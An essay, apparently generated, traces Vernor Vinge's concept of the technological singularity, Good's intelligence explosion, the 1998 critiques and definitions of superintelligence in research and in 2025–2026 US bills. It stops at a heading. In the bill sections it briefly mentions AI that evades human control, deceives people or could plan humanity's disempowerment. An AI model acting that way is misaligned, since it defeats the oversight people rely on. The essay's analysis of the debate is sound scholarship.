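# Superintelligence as smarter-than-human intelligence: Vinge's idea of the singularity and whether it is coherent

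## Where the word "singularity" came from

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "technological singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. He expected such minds to take over invention, and he thought people would find the progress that followed much harder to understand than any before it. Other writers have used the word more loosely for any great acceleration of technology, but Vinge considered smarter minds essential.

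Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. His first story appeared in 1965, and he retired from teaching in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. Three of his novels won the Hugo Award, one of the genre's main prizes. The trade magazine Locus, in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credited him with introducing the concept of the singularity.

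Vinge dated his own use of the term to 1982. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled realising on a scientific panel that things would change very soon after anyone built a machine with human-equivalent intelligence. People would no longer supply the creative impetus, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He used the word in print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

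### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or other mathematical object stops behaving as it does elsewhere. The usual example is the function 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side. As x approaches zero from the negative side, the value falls without limit, reaching −1,000 at x = −0.001. At zero the function has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives one.

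A function can also have a singularity where its value stays finite. The absolute value of x, which is x with any minus sign removed, equals zero at x = 0, and its graph is a V with its corner at that point. The slope is −1 to the left of the corner and +1 to the right. Mathematicians count the corner as a singularity too because it has no single slope.

Scientists run into singularities when they model the world with equations. In *Spacetime singularities*, the physicist Claes Uggla gives the example of a fluid model that predicts infinite pressure at some place and time. No real fluid reaches infinite pressure, so the sensible conclusion is that the model leaves out something that matters under those conditions.

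General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has a more troubling kind of singularity, where the description of space and time themselves breaks down. A particle in free fall follows the straightest possible line through spacetime, and by the standard definition a singularity occurs where such a line stops. Uggla compares this to extending a straight line on a sheet of paper with pencil and ruler until it has to end at the edge of the sheet. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved in the 1960s that such endings occur under very general assumptions, inside black holes and at the start of an expanding universe like ours, but their theorems give almost no information about what happens there.

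In the cases that matter to physicists, the curvature of spacetime also grows without limit as the line approaches its end, but the definition does not require this. A flat sheet of paper rolled into a cone stays flat in the geometer's sense, yet a straight line that runs into the tip cannot continue.

Physicists disagree about what singularities mean. Einstein Online's dictionary entry *singularity* calls them a failure of general relativity and a strong sign that the theory is incomplete. A theory of quantum gravity might describe the same regions without breaking down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many eminent physicists share that view, while others hope that singularities will lead them to phenomena radically unlike anything yet observed.

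### What Vinge borrowed

In his *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that human history would reach a turning point that people could no more see into than the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was more careful fifteen years later, in his 1998 replies to comments on the idea that the economist Robin Hanson had collected from critics and sympathisers. There he explained that he had taken the word from relativity, and ultimately from mathematics, where it marks the point at which a simple model breaks down and people need a more elaborate one. He denied that anything becomes infinite, agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness, and said that he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious associations.

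Vinge needed only for a familiar model to stop working, which can happen while every quantity stays finite. The absolute value function, for example, has no defined slope at its corner, though its value there is finite. That nothing in the physical world can grow forever is therefore a good objection to forecasts of infinite growth, but not to Vinge's idea.

The metaphor's implications for knowledge are less settled. *A Primer on Spacetime Singularities I* (Luminet, 2025) describes singularities as reflecting the limits of predictability in spacetime. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted in the Long Now Foundation's account of Vinge's idea, wrote that the ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity. Vinge sometimes went further. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that he called the event a singularity because things are "completely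 unknowable beyond that point". That is a much stronger claim than that a simple model fails. When relativity fails at the centre of a black hole, physicists look for a better theory rather than conclude that none is possible. The comparison therefore makes it reasonable to expect that old ways of forecasting would fail after smarter-than-human minds arrive, but it does not by itself give a reason to think that every way would fail.

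The word also carries a second image, since Vinge wrote in 1998 that "singularity" was partly meant to convey a wall or a "prediction horizon". A black hole's horizon hides the interior from outside observers because no light can escape from behind it, whereas the singularity is where the theory of the interior breaks down. Someone who cannot see past a horizon may still have a good theory of what lies there. People might merely lack information about a world with greater minds in it, or they might lack the concepts to describe it, and the word "singularity" covers both possibilities.

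### Von Neumann's remark

At least one person had spoken of a singularity in human history before Vinge. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on electronic computing. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which Ulam wrote gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form.

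"Essential singularity" is a technical term in the study of functions of complex numbers. It describes a point near which a function behaves much more wildly than 1/x does near zero. In any region around the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Both men would have known this. The term would be an apt metaphor for a future that could go any way at all, but Ulam does not say whether either of them meant it technically.

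Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, and thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind. He granted in the 2001 interview that the two ideas overlapped, since von Neumann too expected technology to create a situation nobody could know in advance. But for Vinge the change comes because technology produces something smarter than a human being, and without that he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He made the same point in 1998 about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. If people had it without superhuman intelligence, he argued, their tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

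Ulam's text gives Vinge some support. Just before the famous sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann worrying that people might lose their present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. The passage is about a change in human life and interests, and it doesn't mention a smarter-than-human mind. Von Neumann was familiar with the idea of machine intelligence, since by Ulam's account he spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system, but Ulam does not connect that work with the remark about a singularity. The evidence is thin, because it is a single undated sentence that gives the gist of a conversation rather than von Neumann's words, and it is not certain which of the two men chose the term.

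### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician and Second World War codebreaker, added the idea of a smarter-than-human mind to this history. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would be much better at every kind of human thinking than the person who does it best.

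The definition sets a very high standard. A program that plays chess better than anyone doesn't meet it, because chess is one activity among thousands. A machine that only matched a leading mathematician in mathematics, a leading lawyer in law and a leading chemist in chemistry wouldn't meet it either, although no human has ever had such a range. The definition doesn't specify how much better counts as "far".

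Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought engineers would first have to understand the human brain better, which is the subject of most of his abstract. He anticipated Vinge's theme of a future that people cannot foresee when he declined to speculate about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

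On these grounds, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept. That seems fair for what would cause the singularity, but less so for what it would mean. Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, including that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

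### The terms

Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, defines it as any intellect that far exceeds humans' cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's "virtually all" is slightly looser than Good's "all", and his "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones.

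A narrow superhuman system is better than any person at one kind of task but not in general. The chess program Fritz, for example, plays far better than people do but can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. AGI therefore has the breadth that Fritz lacks, but a superintelligence must also far exceed human ability.

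Two more terms come from the theory of computation, which is relevant to whether people could follow a greater mind's thinking. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person or a machine can carry out without judgment or insight. One of the oldest is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, you divide 48 by 18 and keep the remainder, 12; then you divide 18 by 12 and keep the remainder, 6; then you divide 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6. A child can get the right answer this way without knowing why the method works.

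A problem is computable if some algorithm gives the correct answer in every case after a finite number of steps. Some clearly stated problems are not computable. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A bigger or faster computer would not remove this limit, so a superintelligence running on a computer would face it too. A computable problem may still be impossible to solve in practice. Perfect play in chess is computable because the number of possible positions is finite, but there are far too many for any existing computer to work through.

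These terms let us ask what Vinge claimed and whether it is coherent. What would make a mind smarter than a human one, and is there a single scale of intelligence on which one mind can be far above another? Would a human-like mind that only ran much faster be enough, or must a smarter mind differ in kind? Could people understand such a mind, or at least predict what it would do? What would follow from its existence? Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030, so we can also ask how that forecast looks in December 2026.

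## What Vinge claimed

Vinge restated his idea many times between 1983 and 2010. He always held that technology could produce minds greater than human ones, but what he said about how likely this was, how quickly events would then move and how much people could know about those events changed.

### The *Omni* article

The main passage of Vinge's 1983 article, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge wrote that when this happened, the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He gave no probability and no date more specific than "soon."

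Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, believed the singularity already troubled some writers in the genre because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. People would presumably build greater minds long before they reached the stars, and after that human authors could no longer portray the characters. He thought a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

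Ten years later Vinge described the same difficulty as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers who tried to work out the consequences of technology could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they reached the unknowable much sooner. This partly reflects novelists' need for characters that readers can sympathise with. It is poor evidence about the future, since a world can be unsuitable for a novel and still be roughly predictable. The nuclear war is more informative, because it means that Vinge expected the singularity from the start only if no catastrophe came first, a condition he repeated in his later talks.

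### The argument of 1993

The NASA paper gives the reasons behind the prediction. Vinge didn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving.
2. With good enough hardware, people can create greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of four routes.
3. Nobody will stop them, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only lets someone else get there first.
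4. Therefore technology will create greater-than-human intelligence (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Minds that can try out possibilities faster make faster progress.
6. Therefore progress will be much faster once greater-than-human minds drive it (from 4 and 5).
7. Progress can include the making of better minds.
8. Therefore greater minds will make still greater ones, at shorter and shorter intervals (from 6 and 7).
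9. Human models of the future work only while people, or minds like theirs, are the ones making progress. (Vinge leaves this assumption unstated.)
10. Therefore people will have to discard those models (from 8 and 9).

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the user could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge called the approach through networks and closer links "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He thought the Internet, as a combination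 of people and machines, was advancing fastest and might reach superhuman intelligence first. So the first superhuman mind in Vinge's sense could be a person with an extraordinarily good computer, or a great many people linked together, rather than a machine.

Vinge also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and Vinge (2010) still counted the broad range of relevant projects among the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely. The number of routes helps more if they can fail independently. Suppose that each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76 per cent. Now suppose that every route needs hardware to keep improving, that there is a 50 per cent chance it will, and that each route has a 60 per cent chance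 of succeeding if it does. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 49 per cent, because a halt in hardware would stop them all.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three of his routes depended largely on hardware, and he later added to the essay that the biological route also depends on it, though indirectly. He did not think hardware was enough. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

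Vinge based his claim about speed on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a variation through the survival or death of real animals, while people can run the test in their heads. When the climate turns colder, a species may need thousands of years to grow thicker fur, but a person can picture the coming winter and sew a coat. Vinge argued that computers running such tests much faster would take us as far from the human past as people have come from other animals. This is a good reason to expect faster progress where thinking is the slow part of the work, but a weaker one where researchers must wait for results, as when a drug trial has to follow patients for five years.

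Vinge said little to support his further claim that smarter minds would make still smarter ones. He saw no reason why progress should not include this. A little later he quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which does give a reason to expect it.

Vinge's conclusion that people must discard their models does not follow from speed alone. If a century of ordinary invention happened in one year, it would be very hard to live through, but people could in principle understand each invention. His conclusion requires minds that differ from ours in kind, which he called strong superhumanity. To distinguish them from merely fast minds, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at human insight. He thought that considering strongly superhuman minds would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity, and complained that most speculation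 considered only the fast ones.

He was also less certain than his abstract suggests. There he writes that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but in the body of the paper he admits that the singularity may never happen. He says this could be the case if Penrose and the philosopher John Searle are right in their arguments against thinking machines. But he ruled out a deliberate halt, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

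Kelly (1995) recorded a much shorter version in *Singular Visionary*. Vinge told him that there were many apocalyptic visions but that his own was "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, it was only a small leap to imagine that they would soon make smarter ones, or cause machines to make them. This version leaves out the networks, the close links between people and computers, the biology and the hardware trend.

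### Why superhuman minds were the essence

In the 1993 paper, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" because he thought that without it, technical progress would produce more than human minds could properly absorb.

Vinge had the same worry about computers as about nanotechnology, that the design work would become too complex for people. If they can't automate enough of it, better hardware stops producing better results. Buyers then have less reason to want faster machines, so manufacturers slow down. Research on new materials also suffers, since it depends on new generations of computers. Hardware improvement eventually levels off, even if the laws of physics would have allowed it to continue.

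In his 1998 replies, Vinge gave this possibility a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The counterpoint is that the effectiveness of the best achievable software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware's power adds the same amount. If each doubling adds one unit of effectiveness, ten doublings make the hardware about a thousand times more powerful and bring the software to 10 units. Twenty doublings make the hardware about a million times more powerful but bring the software only to 20. Vinge did not assert that the formula was true, and he admitted that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

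In a world that ran into such a limit, Vinge wrote, people would have very powerful hardware but no ability to push it further, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). Vinge reported that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his projections. Both men therefore thought that progress would end unless minds greater than ours carried it on.

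In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) cited "Edelson's law", named after Steve Edelson, which states that the number of important insights that nobody is making grows exponentially. Discoveries accumulate faster than people can connect them, which explains Vinge's earlier phrase about technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. If progress stopped, people would have thousands of years to work through the backlog, the population would fall peacefully, and everyone would enjoy a high standard of living. Vinge thought this less plausible than a long series of disasters and recoveries.

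Vinge did not count rapid invention, or even great wealth, as a singularity. He thought both would be temporary as long as human minds remained the limit.

### The exchange of 1998

The fullest early criticism came in 1998. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one part of it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join them on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Good, Stent and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the contributions as a book chapter, also titled *A critical discussion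 of Vinge's singularity concept*.

Most people Vinge had spoken to doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He noticed that his critics in 1998, by contrast, most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The philosopher Max More thought human-level machines were fairly plausible, but a quick step from there to superintelligence was much less so.

Hanson also saw no reason to think that progress would stop without superhuman minds. One person can handle only so much complexity, he wrote, but groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone, and they manage systems that no single person could. If he was right, a purely human world would not end in Stent's golden age, and superhuman minds are less essential to continued progress than Vinge believed. Vinge's case for a ceiling rests largely on the trouble people have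 with very large software projects. That is real evidence of a difficulty, but people have often found new ways to organise work that had become too complicated for the old ones.

In his replies Vinge reduced his idea to two claims:

1. If technology keeps progressing for some years more, people may plausibly create superhuman intelligence.
2. If superhuman intelligence exists, progress will take forms that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances were.

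Vinge's idea of the singularity no longer included the claims from 1993 that it would come by a certain date, that nobody could prevent it, that progress would speed up or that greater minds would build still greater ones. He still held these opinions. In the same replies he said that he expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

Hanson was disappointed. He had wanted a focused debate about a specific theory, but he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but he kept them out of the concept and, Hanson complained, would not defend them. Hanson thought those opinions were the part worth arguing about. Most people would grant that changes like these could happen over a billion years. Vinge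 differed in suggesting that they would probably take only a few years once superhuman machines existed.

### Whether the shorter version could be false

Hanson had a good case against the first claim. The claim applies only if technology keeps progressing, so a century of stagnation would not count against it. The claim is that superhuman intelligence is plausible, and plausible things often fail to happen. "Some years more" has no definite length. A proof that no physical system can think better than a person would refute the claim, but without one its defenders could always ask for more time.

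Vinge did set time limits elsewhere. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket to any point in time, he chose fifty years into the future. He said that if his ideas were true, the singularity would have happened by then, and if they were false, fifty years would probably be long enough to learn in detail why it could not. In 1998 he suggested a similar exercise, in which it is 2050, the singularity has not happened, and you must write an essay on why the failure was obvious all along. Setting a date makes it possible to show that the claim is wrong, but Hanson objected that Vinge treated the dates as a personal opinion and not as part of the theory.

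The second claim has more content than Hanson allowed, because a change can be enormous and still easy to understand. Suppose everyone became a hundred times richer because existing goods became much cheaper. Life would change a great deal, but a present-day economist could understand what had happened. Vinge's claim would then be false, even if superhuman minds had produced the wealth.

Vinge's claim would also be false if the discoveries of superhuman minds were like past discoveries, baffling at first but learnable later. A physicist of 1900 who opened a transistor radio could not have explained how it worked, but could have learned the theory with a few years of teaching. For Vinge to be right, some of the new progress would have to be impossible for people to learn this way, or at least require something very different from more years of study.

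The claim needs to specify whose understanding counts. Most people today can't explain how a telephone works, so by the average person's standard, much past progress is already beyond understanding, and the contrast Vinge wanted disappears. It makes more sense to ask what the best specialists could understand, given time and a patient teacher. Read that way, the claim is definite enough that it could be false, but nobody can test it directly until superhuman minds exist.

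### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom, who also commented in 1998, thought the word "singularity" covered at least three different things, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means that technology begins to develop extremely fast. Superintelligence means that someone creates minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability means that people cannot predict what will happen beyond some point. Bostrom stressed how strong this last claim is, since it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not merely that we lack it.

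Any of the three claims could be true without the others. Bostrom thought advanced nanotechnology would make progress very fast by present standards even without superintelligence, though he would not have called the result a singularity. A superintelligence might exist while progress stayed moderate, if it had to wait years for experiments and factories. People might also foresee the main features of a world with both extremely fast progress and superintelligence.

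Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom asked which of them belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrives and technology advances rapidly, but people can predict a good deal about the result, one could say either that there has been no singularity or that there has been one and Vinge misunderstood its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but said that people would misunderstand one another until they settled it.

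In partial reply, Vinge described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and supported this with his 1993 comparison of natural selection, human thought and faster machines. He therefore expected the singularity to bring very fast progress, but did not include such progress in the word's meaning.

Vinge was less clear about whether Unpredictability is part of the definition. In his two claims, he presents the difficulty of understanding as a consequence of superhuman minds, which suggests that a predictable singularity would still be a singularity. Yet he had told Kelly that he chose the word because people could know nothing beyond that point, and in 1993 he had called the event a point where "our models must be discarded". The two-claim version is better because, if unpredictability were part of the definition, Vinge could never be wrong about it. Any superhuman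 world that people managed to predict would not count as a singularity. If the definition covers only the arrival of greater minds, it leaves open whether people could understand or predict what follows.

### The talks of 2005 and 2007

By 2005 Vinge was presenting the singularity as one possible future among several. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection, and offered four scenarios instead. Computing might collapse, because civilisation depended on semiconductor chips that could all fail together. Hardware might stop improving and leave programmers with old software forever. Governments might use computers to enforce the law everywhere. Or hardware might keep improving long enough to produce our successors, which he considered the most likely non-disastrous future.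 He had based his 1993 forecast largely on the hardware trend, but he now thought the end of that trend was worth planning for.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing". He defined it as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, and distinguished two ways it might arrive. In a soft takeoff, the transition lasts for years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it is over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. He counted both as singularities, so his definition no longer required the sudden runaway that dominates the 1993 paper. He also added a new route to the singularity, through vast numbers of small linked processors built into ordinary objects.

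Vinge gave his most demanding definition in the 2007 talk, where he spoke of creating, or becoming, creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that out-thought every scientist but wrote dull novels would not meet this definition, though it might well have greater-than-human intelligence by the standard of 1993. The 2007 definition is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but Good also required the machine to be far ahead of humans.

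Vinge strengthened the claim about knowledge at the same time. He said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The two claims of 1998 concern a difference in how well people understand things, which leaves room for partial understanding, but a flatworm doesn't understand opera at all. Vinge remarked that his statement makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, and he spent the rest of the talk on futures without a singularity.

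Vinge (2010) kept this definition but reconsidered the analogy behind it. He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but now thought the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match. This suggests many new kinds of mind appearing at once, rather than the older comparison's single new kind that overtakes the rest.

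The main versions compare as follows:

| Version | What would happen | What people could know about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 article | People will soon create greater intelligences | The world passes far beyond human understanding |
| 1993 paper | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | People must discard their models |
| 1995 interview | Smarter machines follow soon after machines as smart as people | Nothing |
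| 1998 replies | Superhuman intelligence is plausible if progress continues | Progress is qualitatively harder to understand |
| September 2005 talk | Creativity and intellect surpass those of present-day humans, though this is not certain | What follows is less knowable and less predictable |
| 2007 talk | Creatures surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect | Events are unimaginable |

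Vinge became more cautious about whether the singularity would happen, but his statements about what people could know went back and forth, so he did not retreat steadily from a strong claim to a weak one. His 1998 replies offer an explanation. In them he called the modest claim "still very credible" and said that his intuition supported the stronger one, although he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. It is reasonable to conclude that he was prepared to defend the modest claim and only suspected that the stronger one, with its flatworm comparison, was true.

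### Three schools of thought

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for theories that Vinge had never held. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence and one of the thirteen commenters, sorted these theories into three schools. Each school had a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change holds that technology helps create more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

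The event horizon school of thought about the singularity comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and far stranger than one with better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future will be absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist, because you would have to be at least as smart as they are to know what they would do.

The third school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Good and himself, expects the intelligence explosion Good described. In the strong version, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises very rapidly until it reaches superintelligence.

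The core claims could all be true together: advances in technology speed up further advances, smarter minds make the world stranger, and those minds improve themselves. But the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky showed with a forecast that extends Moore's law to 2099.

A strong believer in accelerating change might predict that computing power will double every two years from 2007 to 2099, which is 46 doublings and an increase of about 70 trillion times. Now suppose that smarter-than-human machines take over chip design in 2030, and that each doubling after that takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the total never reaches four years. Computing power would pass the figure for 2099 before 2034, unless physical limits stopped it. A strong believer in the event horizon would reject both forecasts, on the grounds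 that nobody can say what the new designers would do, or whether they would want faster chips at all.

Vinge's work combines ideas from more than one school. In 1993 he used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when the singularity would come, took the idea of a runaway from Good, and concluded that human models would fail. His use of the hardware trend is consistent with that conclusion because he extended the trend only as far as the arrival of greater minds. The runaway is harder to reconcile with complete unknowability, since saying that progress will be much faster after the singularity is already a prediction about it. The modest 1998 claim avoids this difficulty, because people may know that progress will be fast and still struggle to understand it.

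Kurzweil's use of the word "singularity" differs from Vinge's mainly in how far it allows the future to be forecast. Vinge used it for the point after which familiar ways of forecasting fail, whereas Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in a school that relies on smooth trends to make forecasts. The two writers are closer on how the change might unfold, since Vinge listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) among the accounts of a soft takeoff and thought such accounts gave good grounds for hope.

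In recent philosophy, the word "singularity" is often associated with the intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024) describes a singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. Thorstad argues that defenders of the idea assume far more growth in machine intelligence than the evidence supports. That would be a serious problem for Vinge's 1993 argument, in which greater minds build still greater ones. It would not undermine his two claims of 1998, because they require only that superhuman minds exist and that people find the resulting progress harder to understand.

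## What counts as smarter than human

Vinge never explained exactly what he meant by "greater than human intelligence". Even his most demanding wording, in the 2007 talk, doesn't specify which humans the new minds would surpass or by how much. Anyone who uses the phrase has to decide both, as well as which tasks count. A machine that did most office work better than the median adult could be "smarter than human", and so could a machine that made more discoveries than every physicist alive. But only the second would obviously take over progress in the way Vinge expected.

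### Choosing the humans

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His *FAQ*, from August of that year, gave almost the same definition and added that the intellect could be a human brain with extra circuitry. His 2014 wording, which Erler and Müller (2025) quote in *AI as IA*, mentions only "humans" rather than the best human brains.

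The change could make the standard much easier to meet. The median adult cannot do university mathematics, so a program that passed a second-year exam would greatly exceed the median adult in mathematics while remaining far below any professional mathematician.

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), explicitly ranks systems against adults who have the relevant skill, so it compares a machine's English prose with that of fluent, literate English speakers. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately and reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at the superhuman level.

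Two definitions from 2025 also seem to use individual people as the standard, though the second is less clear. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular result). The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised that October, describes it as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, which is a far higher standard.

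### Choosing the tasks and the margin

Unlike Good, nearly all these authors allow for exceptions. Without them, a mind that had transformed every science could fail the definition because of one odd weakness, such as poor judgment of perfumes. Yudkowsky and Soares also exclude problems on which no mind could do much better than people already do. For example, a careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could do no better against a careful player.

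"Almost every" still doesn't specify how much a weakness should count. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes scoring systems from 0 to 1 on ten capabilities and combining the scores with a geometric mean. If all ten have equal weight, this is the tenth root of the product of the scores. A system that scores 1 on nine capabilities and 0.01 on the tenth has an ordinary average of about 0.90 but a geometric mean of only about 0.63, and a zero on any capability would make the geometric mean zero. Which method is better depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and for some purposes it can.

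The definitions are vaguest about how far a system must surpass humans. Chess ratings can measure such a margin, since a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 10 points in every 11 games. Nobody has a comparable unit for general wisdom, so readers must decide for themselves what "much", "greatly" and "significantly" mean. Morris and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring no minimum margin, so a general system that was only slightly better than the best person at each task would reach their top level.

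### Definitions in American bills

Legislators have set the bar lower. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the largest AI systems take part in a federal testing programme. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

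1. It can operate autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The second condition requires only that a machine match human ability, so it describes what most writers call AGI. The other two conditions concern danger more than intelligence. Under this bill, a machine of ordinary human ability could be a superintelligence if it ran on its own and rewrote its own code. A mind far beyond any person's would not qualify if it only answered questions and could not alter itself.

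Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence outright. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both described the first test as exceeding human cognition, which is a higher bar than matching human performance.

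The second test concerns power, and a system could pass it without being generally intelligent. A program that was very good at planning biological attacks but bad at everything else might qualify. According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That is a fair complaint about the label, since even young children can deceive people. But legislators have a good reason to set a low threshold, because a ban that took effect only once a machine had surpassed everyone might come too late to enforce.

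In the same week, President Donald Trump said that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. This use of the word is even looser, since it would include any chess program.

### Tens of thousands of experts
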